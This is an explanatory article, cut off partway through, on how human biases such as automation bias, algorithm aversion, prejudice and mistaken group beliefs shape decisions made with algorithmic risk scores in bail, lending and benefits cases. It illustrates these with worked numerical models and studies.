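# How human biases and preferences change decisions made with algorithmic advice

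## Algorithmic advice and the person who acts on it

Algorithmic advice is a score, ranking or recommendation that a computer program produces for someone who then makes a decision. Judges receive it about defendants, doctors about patients and loan officers about borrowers. The person who makes the decision is the *operator*, and the person the decision concerns is the *decision subject*. Most operators have *discretion*, the authority to depart from the recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an *override*.

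Public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform officials, not to replace them, according to Busuioc (2020) in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*. Busuioc says that anyone checking such a system has to examine two separate stages: how the algorithm produces its output, and how the official uses that output in making a decision. A biased algorithm does harm only if somebody acts on its output, and even a sound one can contribute to unequal decisions if officials follow it for some people and ignore it for others.

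### A judge and a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In some cases the judge has the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk-scoring tool that dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that the arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed local formula then converts the three scores into a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

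Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the original report on the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomized test of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The PSA's recommendation existed even in cases where the judge didn't see it, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues could compare recommendations with decisions in both groups in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of 943 cases without the PSA and 24.5% of 948 cases with it. Showing the judge the PSA therefore reduced disagreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but most of the disagreement remained. About seven in ten overrides were lenient, with the judge choosing a signature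 bond when the PSA recommended cash bail.

Judges in four Utah counties departed from the PSA's recommendations in the opposite direction from judges in Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah. Judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all their cases, and judges who saw it did so in 46.1%. Both groups released defendants against the recommendation in only about 5% of cases. The Utah and Wisconsin results are not strictly comparable, since each jurisdiction writes its own conversion formula and the Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Even so, nobody could have predicted who would face cash bail in either place from the PSA alone, without knowing about the judges.

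### Why a person still decides

Research on whether experts or formulas predict better is much older than these tools. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professional judgement with a statistical rule, and the rule did at least as well in all of them. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, summarised later research as showing that a properly fitted linear model outperforms clinical intuition when the task is to predict a number from other numbers. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, though they were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical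 Prediction*, describe 743 parole decisions made in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one, yet the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how parolees behaved over the next year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

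Institutions still kept a person in the decision, partly for legal reasons. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the United States, a judicial officer must promptly review any arrest that police make without a warrant, and the Utah judges made their bail decisions during that review. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) notes that many policymakers and scholars also want professionals to have the final word because algorithms can carry over discrimination from the records used to train them. Dawes and colleagues gave less flattering reasons, including professionals' faith in their own judgement and the threat that a formula poses to their status. They also considered the objection that formulas are rigid when circumstances change,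 and replied that analysts can re-estimate a formula as new outcomes come in, whereas clinicians seldom find out how their cases ended.

The better argument for keeping a person is that they may have information the formula lacks. Meehl held that a fair comparison gives the expert and the formula the same data, and Dawes and colleagues found that the formula did better every time under that condition. The few exceptions they knew of came mainly from medicine, where the doctors had examined the patients and the formula did not have their observations. The Dane County judge may be another exception. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judge made, for both missed court dates and violent crime. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released.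 But showing the judge the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

### A model of the advised decision

A small model makes it easier to say what the operator contributes. Let *p* be the operator's own estimate of the chance that the decision subject will do well if approved, for example that a defendant will return to court without a new arrest. Let *s* be the algorithm's estimate of the same chance. The operator's combined estimate is

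(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *s*

where *w* is the *weight on advice*. It runs from 0, when the operator ignores the algorithm, to 1, when the operator adopts its estimate outright. The operator approves if

(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *s* − *c* + *e* ≥ *t*

Here *c*, the preference cost, is how much the operator dislikes approving this particular person, expressed on the same scale as the estimates. The term *e* is random noise, which can be positive or negative. The threshold *t* is the lowest chance of success at which the operator is willing to approve.

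Suppose a defendant's score is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.80, so the recommendation is cash bail. The judge has learned that the defendant has just started a job and lives with family, and puts the chance of success at 0.90. If the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84. With no preference cost or noise, the judge overrides the recommendation and releases the defendant. If the weight is above 0.5, the judge sets bail instead, because the combined estimate falls below the threshold. At a weight of 0.6, for example, it is 0.78.

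If the weight is again 0.3 and the judge mildly dislikes defendants like this one (*c* = 0.05), the total is 0.79 and the judge sets bail. This decision matches the recommendation, so no one could detect the dislike from the court's records. Prejudice can lead a judge to follow an algorithm as easily as to override it. If the judge is also in a good mood that morning (*e* = +0.02), the total is 0.81 and the judge releases the defendant.

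In the simulations of Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, an officer starts with a belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that a person is guilty. Advice changes this belief to *z* raised to the power *β*, plus noise, and the officer intervenes if the result is at least 0.5. A *β* below 1 represents advice that leans towards intervention. With *β* = 0.5 and no noise, an officer who starts at 0.40 ends at 0.63 and intervenes, while an officer who starts at 0.10 ends at 0.32 and does not. As in the linear model at moderate weights, advice mostly changes the decisions of operators who were already close to the threshold.

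### Four sources of an override

*Private information* is relevant information available to the operator but not to the algorithm. It brings *p* closer to the truth. Utah judges read a sworn account of the arrest, usually by the arresting officer, and the PSA's inputs include nothing from it. Anything in that account that bears on the defendant's future conduct is private information. Intuition about facts already in the algorithm's inputs is not. Dawes and colleagues describe research that split expert judgements into a part that a linear formula could reproduce, a consistent remainder that presumably reflected intuition, and random variation. Only the first part had any relation to accuracy.

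A *mistaken belief* moves *p* away from the truth. For example, a judge may think that people without a fixed address rarely return to court when most of them do. Such beliefs are often about groups. Using group membership to estimate something unknown about an individual is called statistical discrimination, whether or not the belief about the group is accurate.

A *preference* changes what the operator does with the estimate but not the estimate itself. The cost *c* is positive for people the operator would rather not approve and negative for favourites. When it reflects a dislike of dealing with a whole group, economists call the result taste-based discrimination. General leniency or severity is also a preference, but it belongs in the threshold *t* because it applies to everyone. A judge whose threshold is lower than the one implicit in the local formula will override the formula leniently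 for all kinds of defendants. That alone could produce the Dane County pattern, and a higher threshold could produce the Utah one.

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied define *noise* as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem", following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. For example, doctors often disagree with one another about a diagnosis, and a doctor who sees the same case twice sometimes reaches a different diagnosis the second time. In the formula, *e* represents one operator's variation from one occasion to the next. Variation between operators also appears as differences in *p*, *w* and *t*.

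These sources look alike from the outside. In the table below, four judges receive the same file with a score of 0.85. The threshold is 0.80, so the algorithm recommends release. Each judge gives the advice a weight of 0.4, and all four set cash bail.

| Judge | Own estimate | Combined estimate | Preference cost | Noise | Total | Source of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65, after reading that the defendant threatened a witness | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | Private information |
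| B | 0.65, from a false belief about the defendant's neighbourhood | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | Mistaken belief |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | Preference |
| D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.78 | Noise |

Judges A and B make the same calculation. The difference between their cases is whether defendants like this one really do worse than the score implies. To find out, a researcher would need to know what happens when such defendants are released, but cannot observe this for the many who are detained. Judge C would make the same decision tomorrow, but would release a defendant with the same prospects from a group that C does not dislike. Judge D might well release this defendant after reading the case again.

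The remedies differ too. If the algorithm's inputs included witness threats, A would not need to override it. Accurate figures about the neighbourhood might change B's mind, but neither remedy would work for C.

### Too much weight on advice, or too little

An operator can also misjudge the advice itself. How much weight it deserves depends on who is more accurate. If the operator's errors and the algorithm's errors are independent, and neither runs systematically in one direction, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

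*w* = (variance of the operator's errors) ÷ (variance of the operator's errors + variance of the algorithm's errors)

If the operator and the algorithm are equally accurate, the weight on the algorithm's advice, *w*, should be 0.5. If the operator's typical error is twice as large as the algorithm's, *w* should be 0.8. In *automation bias*, the operator gives automated advice too much weight because they rely on it instead of checking, and so they miss its errors. In *algorithm aversion*, the operator gives the advice too little weight because it comes from an algorithm, though they would have accepted the same advice from a person.

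The standard demonstration of automation bias used a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

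Asked afterwards, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%. They more likely erred because they had stopped looking at the gauges. An operator who does not look has no *p* to combine with the advice, so *w* becomes 1. Students with the aid still responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. These totals justify less alarm about modern cockpit design than Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) expressed when it covered the paper by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

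The founding experiments on algorithm aversion are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. Before the paid round, participants saw how accurate a statistical model was over 15 forecasts, how accurate they were themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

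Later writers often cited these experiments as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants who had seen no results had either preferred the model or been indifferent. Their own experiments measured *w*, the weight on advice, directly. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate, and *w* was the distance they moved divided by the distance from their first estimate to the advice. Somebody who guesses a man's weight from a photograph at 143 pounds, hears 163 and revises to 152 has moved 9 pounds out of 20, so *w* is 0.45. This was the average among participants who believed the advice of 163 pounds came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21)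 and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the attraction result expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. When participants chose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% picked the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% picked it over themselves. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they ended up less accurate than laypeople. Even people who favour algorithms may underuse them. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.34, although the right weight was close to 1 because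 an average of that many guesses is so much better than a single guess.

Whether people show aversion or over-reliance therefore depends more on the situation than on the kind of person. Operators become averse to an algorithm once they have seen it err, and people give algorithmic advice less weight when it competes with their own judgement or falls in their own field. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the winners of a baseball award and knew of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. Over-reliance is more of a risk when the advice is usually right and checking it competes with other work, as in the flight simulator.

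The same operator may also give algorithmic advice more weight in some cases than in others. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) cites findings that the more confident people are in their first judgement, the less likely they are to accept advice that contradicts it. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so operators may reject advice they should accept. Some operators also give advice more weight when it fits what they already believe about the decision subject's group, a pattern called selective adherence.

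For the same reason, we cannot tell from a count of overrides alone whether operators are averse to algorithms. The Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the PSA's recommendations. The judge predicted missed court dates and violent crime more accurately than the PSA, so giving it limited weight was reasonable. If the PSA had been more accurate, the same rejections would look like harmful distrust of algorithms.

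## Prejudice as a preference and prejudice as a mistaken belief

A loan officer may reject too many applicants from one group because of a preference, such as a dislike of dealing with them, or a mistaken belief, such as an underestimate of how reliably they repay. An accurate algorithmic score can correct the mistaken belief, but an officer who dislikes the applicants may reject them anyway. Economists had studied both kinds of discrimination for decades when the researcher Bryce Goodman connected their work to algorithms in 2016.

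### Goodman on uncertainty bias

In *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing*, Goodman (2016) relates algorithmic discrimination to the economic literature and considers how well the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with it. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman use a simulated lender to illustrate *uncertainty bias*, an idea they credit to another of Goodman's 2016 papers, *Computer says no: Economic models of (algorithmic) discrimination*.

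In the simulation, white and non-white applicants all have a 95% chance of repaying. The algorithm estimates that chance from a dataset of 500 people and offers a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 90%. White applicants always get loans, but non-white applicants get none when they make up less than 30% of the population, because the interval around their estimate is too wide.

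The 30% figure follows from the size of the dataset. The algorithm is a logistic regression, which works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). For *n* people who each repay with probability 0.95, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1 ÷ √(*n* × 0.95 × 0.05). With 450 white and 50 non-white people, the interval starts at about 93% for white applicants and 84% for non-white applicants. It starts above 90% only once a group has about 145 members, or 29% of the 500 people.

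The estimates for both groups are right on average, and no one in this example dislikes either group. Non-white applicants lose out because the lender is cautious and has little data on them. A loan officer with little experience of a group could reason the same way. Goodman and Flaxman add that the problem can grow if the algorithm collects most of its new data from the group it already favours.

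### Becker's taste for discrimination

The economist Gary Becker published the standard account of discrimination as a preference in 1957. *Recitation 11* (Olssen and McKelway, 2020), which is taught to students at MIT, presents a version in which employers lose satisfaction from hiring women but not from hiring men. Prejudiced firms therefore behave as if women or minority workers cost more than they do, according to *Tweaking Becker (1957)* (Hull, 2015). If the wage is 20 and the employer's distaste for hiring women is equivalent to a cost of 3, the employer hires a woman only if her work is worth at least 23.

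The same reasoning applies to lending. Suppose a lender gains $300 if a borrower repays and loses $700 if the borrower defaults. The expected profit on a loan with repayment probability *p* is 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*), or 1,000*p* − 700, so the lender breaks even at *p* = 0.70. A lender who requires a repayment probability of 0.78 from members of group B behaves as if every loan to them cost an extra $80. This lender turns away a group B applicant whose repayment probability is 0.75 and gives up an expected profit of $50.

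Becker's model predicts that competition will eventually drive prejudiced firms out of the market, because prejudice costs them money. Hull describes two puzzles that follow from this model: Kenneth Arrow asked in 1972 why such firms survive, and Glen Cain asked in 1986 why there is a wage gap if prejudice is rare. The second puzzle arises because workers can avoid the most prejudiced employers, so the gap in Becker's model depends on the marginal discriminator, the firm that is just indifferent about hiring from the group, rather than on the average firm's prejudice.

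Many operators who receive algorithmic advice face no such competition. Defendants cannot take their case to a less prejudiced judge, and a court does not go bankrupt because it detains the wrong people. Even in business, the fairer system is not always more profitable. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) models a firm in which a person first hires or rejects disadvantaged applicants and learns the true qualifications only of those hired. If that person discriminates heavily enough, the firm earns a higher average profit over time with an algorithm that transmits the bias than with one that reverses it.

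Hull also describes a later model by Matthew Goldberg in which prejudiced firms get extra satisfaction from hiring white workers. In the model of the advised decision, this is a negative preference cost for group A instead of a positive one for group B. Favouritism creates a group gap just as dislike does, but the operator then errs mostly by approving cases that should be rejected.

### Phelps, Arrow and beliefs about groups

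Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, treats it and taste-based discrimination as the two traditional frameworks in economics. In the model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, an employer sees an imperfect signal of a person's ability, such as a test score, and combines it with the average for the person's group:

estimate = (1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × individual signal

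Here *r* is the reliability of the signal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a loan officer thinks that the average repayment probability is 0.75 in group A and 0.55 in group B, and gives an applicant's file a reliability of 0.5. Two applicants, one from each group, have identical files that indicate a repayment probability of 0.75. The officer estimates 0.75 for the applicant from group A and 0.65 for the applicant from group B.

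If the officer is right about the averages, these are the best estimates available from the file, although the applicant from group B may reasonably object to being judged by other people's defaults. If group B's true average is also 0.75, the correct estimate is 0.75 for both applicants, and the officer's false belief has lowered the group B applicant's estimate by 0.10. Olssen and McKelway, following work by Aislinn Bohren and colleagues, call this *inaccurate statistical discrimination*. Anyone who assumes that the officer knows the true averages will wrongly conclude that the officer rejected the applicant out of dislike, the kind of prejudice Becker described.

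Groups can also differ in how informative the signal is. Suppose the officer correctly puts both groups' averages at 0.75, but the file has a reliability of only 0.2 for group B. An excellent applicant whose file indicates 0.90 then gets an estimate of 0.78 in group B, compared with 0.825 in group A. Weak applicants from group B benefit, because their estimates also stay close to the average. An algorithm with better data on individuals would help the strong applicants and hurt the weak ones.

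Arrow's 1973 theory explains how a belief can become true because people act on it. Suppose employers expect few members of group B to have trained for skilled work, and so rarely give them skilled jobs. Training then pays less for members of group B, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right even if the groups began with identical abilities. An algorithm trained on the resulting records will accurately predict less training in group B, and its advice will confirm what the employers already believed.

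False beliefs can survive for a simpler reason as well. A lender who rejects everyone from group B never sees any of them repay.

### One loan application

An applicant from group B has a true repayment probability of 0.75. The loan requires 0.70, but the loan officer guesses 0.65. The officer also has a distaste for lending to group B, with a preference cost of 0.08. An algorithm gives an accurate score of 0.75, and the officer fully believes it.

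| Situation | Officer's estimate | Preference cost | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, with distaste | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.57 | Reject |
| No advice, no distaste | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | Reject |
| Accurate advice, with distaste | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 | Reject |
| Accurate advice, no distaste | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Approve |

The advice corrects the officer's guess but doesn't get this applicant the loan, though it does help others. Suppose the true probabilities in both groups are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00, and the officer underestimates everyone in group B by 0.10 but judges group A correctly. Without advice, an applicant from group B needs a true probability of 0.88, and the officer rejects 76% of the group, compared with 40% of group A. If the officer receives accurate advice and fully believes it, the threshold for group B falls to 0.78 and the rejection rate to 56%. The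 gap between the groups shrinks from 36 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap is due entirely to distaste.

### Does accurate advice remove discrimination?

The argument that accurate advice removes discrimination needs four premises:

1. Operators treat a group worse because they underestimate its members.
2. The algorithm estimates each member's prospects accurately.
3. Operators adopt the algorithm's estimate.
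4. Operators who have the same estimate for two people treat them alike.

Underestimation explains part of what happens in the loan example, and it may explain most of the discrimination in some workplaces or courts. But an operator can also discriminate when they are right that a group's average is lower. Advice can still reduce discrimination in that case, because an operator who has a good estimate for the individual needs the group average less.

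The algorithm's accuracy depends on its data, which may include few records for a small group, as in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, or may reflect earlier discrimination. Even an algorithm that predicts well can preserve inequality of the kind Arrow described, in which discrimination has already changed how people behave.

Operators rarely adopt advice completely. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave it an average weight of 0.45. A loan officer who did the same would move from 0.65 to 0.695, just short of the required 0.70, and would reject the applicant even without any distaste. The officer in the example needs to give the advice a weight of at least 0.5 to change the decision, and a weight of exactly 0.5 is enough only if the preference cost is zero.

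The argument fails when discrimination is taste-based, because it assumes that people with equal estimates get equal treatment. Taste-based discrimination means treating people differently even when their prospects are the same, so more accurate estimates cannot remove it. The officer with a preference cost of 0.08 would reject the applicant however precise the score was.

A designer might still influence such an officer by showing less information. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, cite a result by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow that a designer can sometimes improve decisions by choosing what information to reveal when the decision-maker has different preferences. Suppose the algorithm shows only "approve" for every applicant at or above 0.70. In the population described above, those applicants average 0.85. An officer who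 knows nothing else about them subtracts 0.08, gets 0.77 and approves them all, including the applicant at 0.75. This works only if the officer cannot tell the applicants apart by other means, and it also hides detail that might help an unprejudiced officer notice a mistake.

Other researchers have tried to change the operators. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) randomly assigned participants to either feedback about their own bias or guidance from a machine, and tested them before and after. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), whose title states its main finding, asked non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with fairness explanations added. The researchers balanced the unassisted cases by sex, ethnicity and actual reoffending, so participants could not justify a gap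 between groups by citing different reoffending rates. A smaller gap in either experiment could mean that participants had corrected a mistaken belief or that they had set a preference aside. The difference matters outside the laboratory because an operator who has only set a preference aside may act on it again once the guidance or explanations stop.

### Removing the group from the algorithm

A common precaution against biased algorithms is to remove sensitive attributes such as race or gender from their inputs. Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR's rules on sensitive data left regulators with a dilemma. If the rules cover only the sensitive variables, removing them achieves little, because other variables carry much of the same information. A postcode can reveal race, for example. If the rules also cover every variable correlated with a sensitive one, complying may be impossible in a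 large dataset and could leave the algorithm nearly useless.

Gillis and colleagues identify a different problem, which arises even when removal works perfectly. The operator can usually still see which group a person belongs to. If the operator has a false belief about that group, an algorithm that ignores groups provides no information to correct it.

In the model, the operator tries to estimate an outcome for each person as accurately as possible. The operator starts with a belief about each group's average and then sees one of two averages from past records. *Group-blind* advice is the average for everyone who shares the person's characteristics other than group. *Group-aware* advice is the average for those who also belong to the person's group. The operator combines the belief and the advice according to how reliable each is, as in the formula for the best weight on advice.

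For example, suppose a lender rates past borrowers out of 100 on how well they repaid. Among borrowers who are otherwise alike, the true averages are 75 in group A and 73 in group B. The loan officer believes they are 75 and 65. The officer's beliefs about the two averages are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5. Individual borrowers vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 20. The algorithm has records of 96 borrowers, half from each group.

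With group-aware advice, the variance of the officer's belief is 25 and the variance of the advice is 400 ÷ 48, or about 8.3. The best weight on the advice is 25 ÷ (25 + 8.3) = 0.75. For group B, the officer moves three-quarters of the way from 65 to 73, to 71. The best weight on group-blind advice is also 0.75, but this advice concerns only the overall average. The officer expected an average of 70 and the advice gives about 74, so the officer raises both estimates by three-quarters of the difference, or 3 points. The table gives the average results.

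| Who decides, and with what | Group A | Group B | Group gap in estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| Officer without advice | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Algorithm alone, group-blind | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Algorithm alone, group-aware | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| Officer with group-blind advice | 78 | 68 | 10 |
| Officer with group-aware advice | 75 | 71 | 4 |

Removing group membership from the algorithm's inputs eliminates the gap if the algorithm decides alone, but if the officer decides, it raises the gap from 4 to 10, the same as without advice. If a loan requires a rating of at least 70, an officer with group-blind advice would approve group A's typical applicant and reject group B's, while one with group-aware advice would approve both. Gillis and colleagues work with estimates and leave a full treatment of yes-or-no decisions for later, though they expect their main conclusions to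 carry over.

A group-blind algorithm can also be more accurate than a group-aware one on its own, yet lead to less accurate decisions by the officer. Excluding unavoidable variation between borrowers, the algorithm's average squared error is about 5.2 if it is group-blind and 8.3 if it is group-aware, because splitting the records in two makes each average noisier. The officer's error is about 19.3 with group-blind advice and 6.7 with group-aware advice. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would recommend the group-blind version as fairer and more accurate, but it would make the officer's decisions less fair and less accurate.

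Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples. If an operator overestimates the gap between otherwise similar people, group-aware advice will almost certainly make the operator's gap smaller than group-blind advice would. The proof assumes that the records are unbiased and that data can change the operator's mind. It also assumes that the operator wants to be accurate, so it applies to mistaken beliefs and not to tastes. An officer with a distaste for group B would still count that distaste against its applicants, whichever kind of advice the lender provided.

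The economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr found a similar effect in a field experiment on hiring that didn't involve an algorithm. According to Gillis and colleagues, the experiment found that racial discrimination in callbacks increased when job applications stopped asking about past felonies. Employers who didn't know whether an applicant had a felony record may have relied on their beliefs about the applicant's racial group instead.

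Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a maths test, with a reward for accuracy. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, together with an average score for similar people. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's gender. Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw the combined average predicted that men had done better. Among those who saw the gender-specific average, the predicted difference between men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

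The preliminary results fit the model's prediction about the overall gap, but the explanation was different. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same distribution of age and education, participants given gender-blind averages rated them about equally, so they showed no obvious prejudice against women with similar profiles. Instead, they apparently misunderstood how education relates to maths performance for each gender, and fewer of the women had a four-year degree. Among otherwise similar people, gender-specific averages widened the difference in ratings in women's favour, bringing it closer to the true difference. The experiment shows that group-aware advice can correct a mistaken belief, but it does not test the particular belief in the model, that one group does worse than otherwise similar members of another.

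This does not settle whether an algorithm should use gender or race. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge legal and ethical objections that their model leaves out. Biased records could also make group-aware advice misleading. If past lenders had recorded group B's repayments unfairly, separate averages would pass that unfairness on to an officer who might otherwise have judged the group more accurately.

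### Detecting discrimination when a person decides

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. Someone accused of discrimination can usually offer a respectable reason for each decision, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the target, the inputs and the training data. They can also change only the applicant's group in a file and run the algorithm again, a test they can't perform on a loan officer's past decision.

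Goodman and Flaxman made the related point that people can identify and correct some kinds of algorithmic discrimination in a way that they cannot with human judgement. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* likewise assumes that written scores limit blatant taste-based discrimination, since an outside agency can check them. Such checks depend on records, and Kleinberg and co-authors wanted a requirement to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to make it available for examination and experiment. They warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Gillis and colleagues note that *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) includes prejudiced people who use an algorithm's predictions in its analysis.

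Kleinberg and co-authors contrasted decisions by algorithms with decisions by people for clarity, but recognised that in practice people may override algorithms. Their case is much weaker for those mixed decisions. In the loan example, an investigator who changed the applicant's group and reran the algorithm would get 0.75 both times and correctly conclude that the score was fair. The applicant would still have no loan, because it was the officer who discriminated.

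The score does let the investigator compare decisions about applicants with the same score. If the officer approves everyone from group A with a score of 0.75 and rejects everyone from group B with that score, the officer cannot explain the difference by claiming that group B's applicants had worse scores. Without an algorithm, the investigator would have to construct such a comparison from the files.

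Unequal treatment of applicants with the same score could come from private information or a mistaken belief instead of dislike. The lender could ask the officer to write down an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying after seeing the advice. An officer who writes 0.75 and still rejects the applicant seems to be acting on a preference, but an officer who expects an audit could write 0.65 to justify the rejection. Researchers can learn more by comparing overrides with what later happened to the people concerned.

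An investigator also has to look for overrides that help group A. Suppose an officer has no dislike of group B but favours group A, with a preference cost of −0.08, and fully believes the scores. The officer approves members of group A with scores as low as 0.62, against the algorithm's recommendation, but rejects members of group B with the same scores. These rejections all agree with the algorithm, so a search for overrides against group B would find nothing.

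## Following the same advice for some people and not for others

An operator may readily accept unfavourable advice about one group but question the same advice about another. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, which means following algorithmic advice more often when it matches one's stereotypes or prior beliefs.

### One hundred flags in each group

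Suppose a benefits office pays 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, A and B. An algorithm flags 100 people in each group for possible fraud, and a caseworker decides which flags to investigate. The caseworker follows 60 flags in group A and 80 in group B. An auditor who examined only the flags would find no difference between the groups, even though group B faces 20 more investigations.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 flags in each group are wrong. A caseworker with automation bias, who follows every flag without checking, investigates 30 innocent people in each group. The selective caseworker checks group A's flags carefully and catches all 30 errors, but catches only 10 in group B. If this caseworker also mistakenly dismisses 10 sound flags in each group, the totals are again 60 and 80 investigations, and all 20 of the extra investigations in group B are of innocent people. Automation bias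 does more harm overall in this example, but it harms both groups equally because the caseworker ignores who the claimant is. It would create a gap between the groups only if the algorithm made more errors about one of them.

Selective adherence is also narrower than confirmation bias, the general tendency to seek out and accept evidence for what one already believes. A doctor who accepts a computer's diagnosis because it agrees with her own may be showing confirmation bias, but this need not disadvantage any group of patients. Discrimination becomes a risk when the advice confirms a belief about a group.

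The numbers 80 and 60 do not measure how much the flags influenced the caseworker, who might have investigated some of these people anyway. The table shows two caseworkers, K and L, who follow the same numbers of flags.

| Investigations among the 100 flagged people | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| K without advice | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| K with advice | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| L without advice | 20 | 60 | 40 |
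| L with advice | 60 | 80 | 20 |

K treats the groups alike when working alone. The flags then change K's mind about 20 of the other 60 people in group A and 40 of the other 60 in group B, so the advice creates the gap. L is prejudiced from the start, but the flags change L's mind about half of the remaining people in each group (40 of 80 in group A and 20 of 40 in group B), so the advice halves the gap. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) draws a similar distinction in a model of judges. It defines a judge's responsiveness as the chance of following a recommendation the judge would otherwise have gone against. The rate of agreement is at least as high, because judges sometimes agree with the algorithm anyway. To tell K from L, a researcher therefore needs to know what operators decide without advice.

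### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about the employment of school teachers, using a prediction of how well each teacher would perform.

The first experiment had 605 participants and tested only for automation bias. The prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and participants were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. If people defer to algorithms in particular, they should have followed the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that they did.

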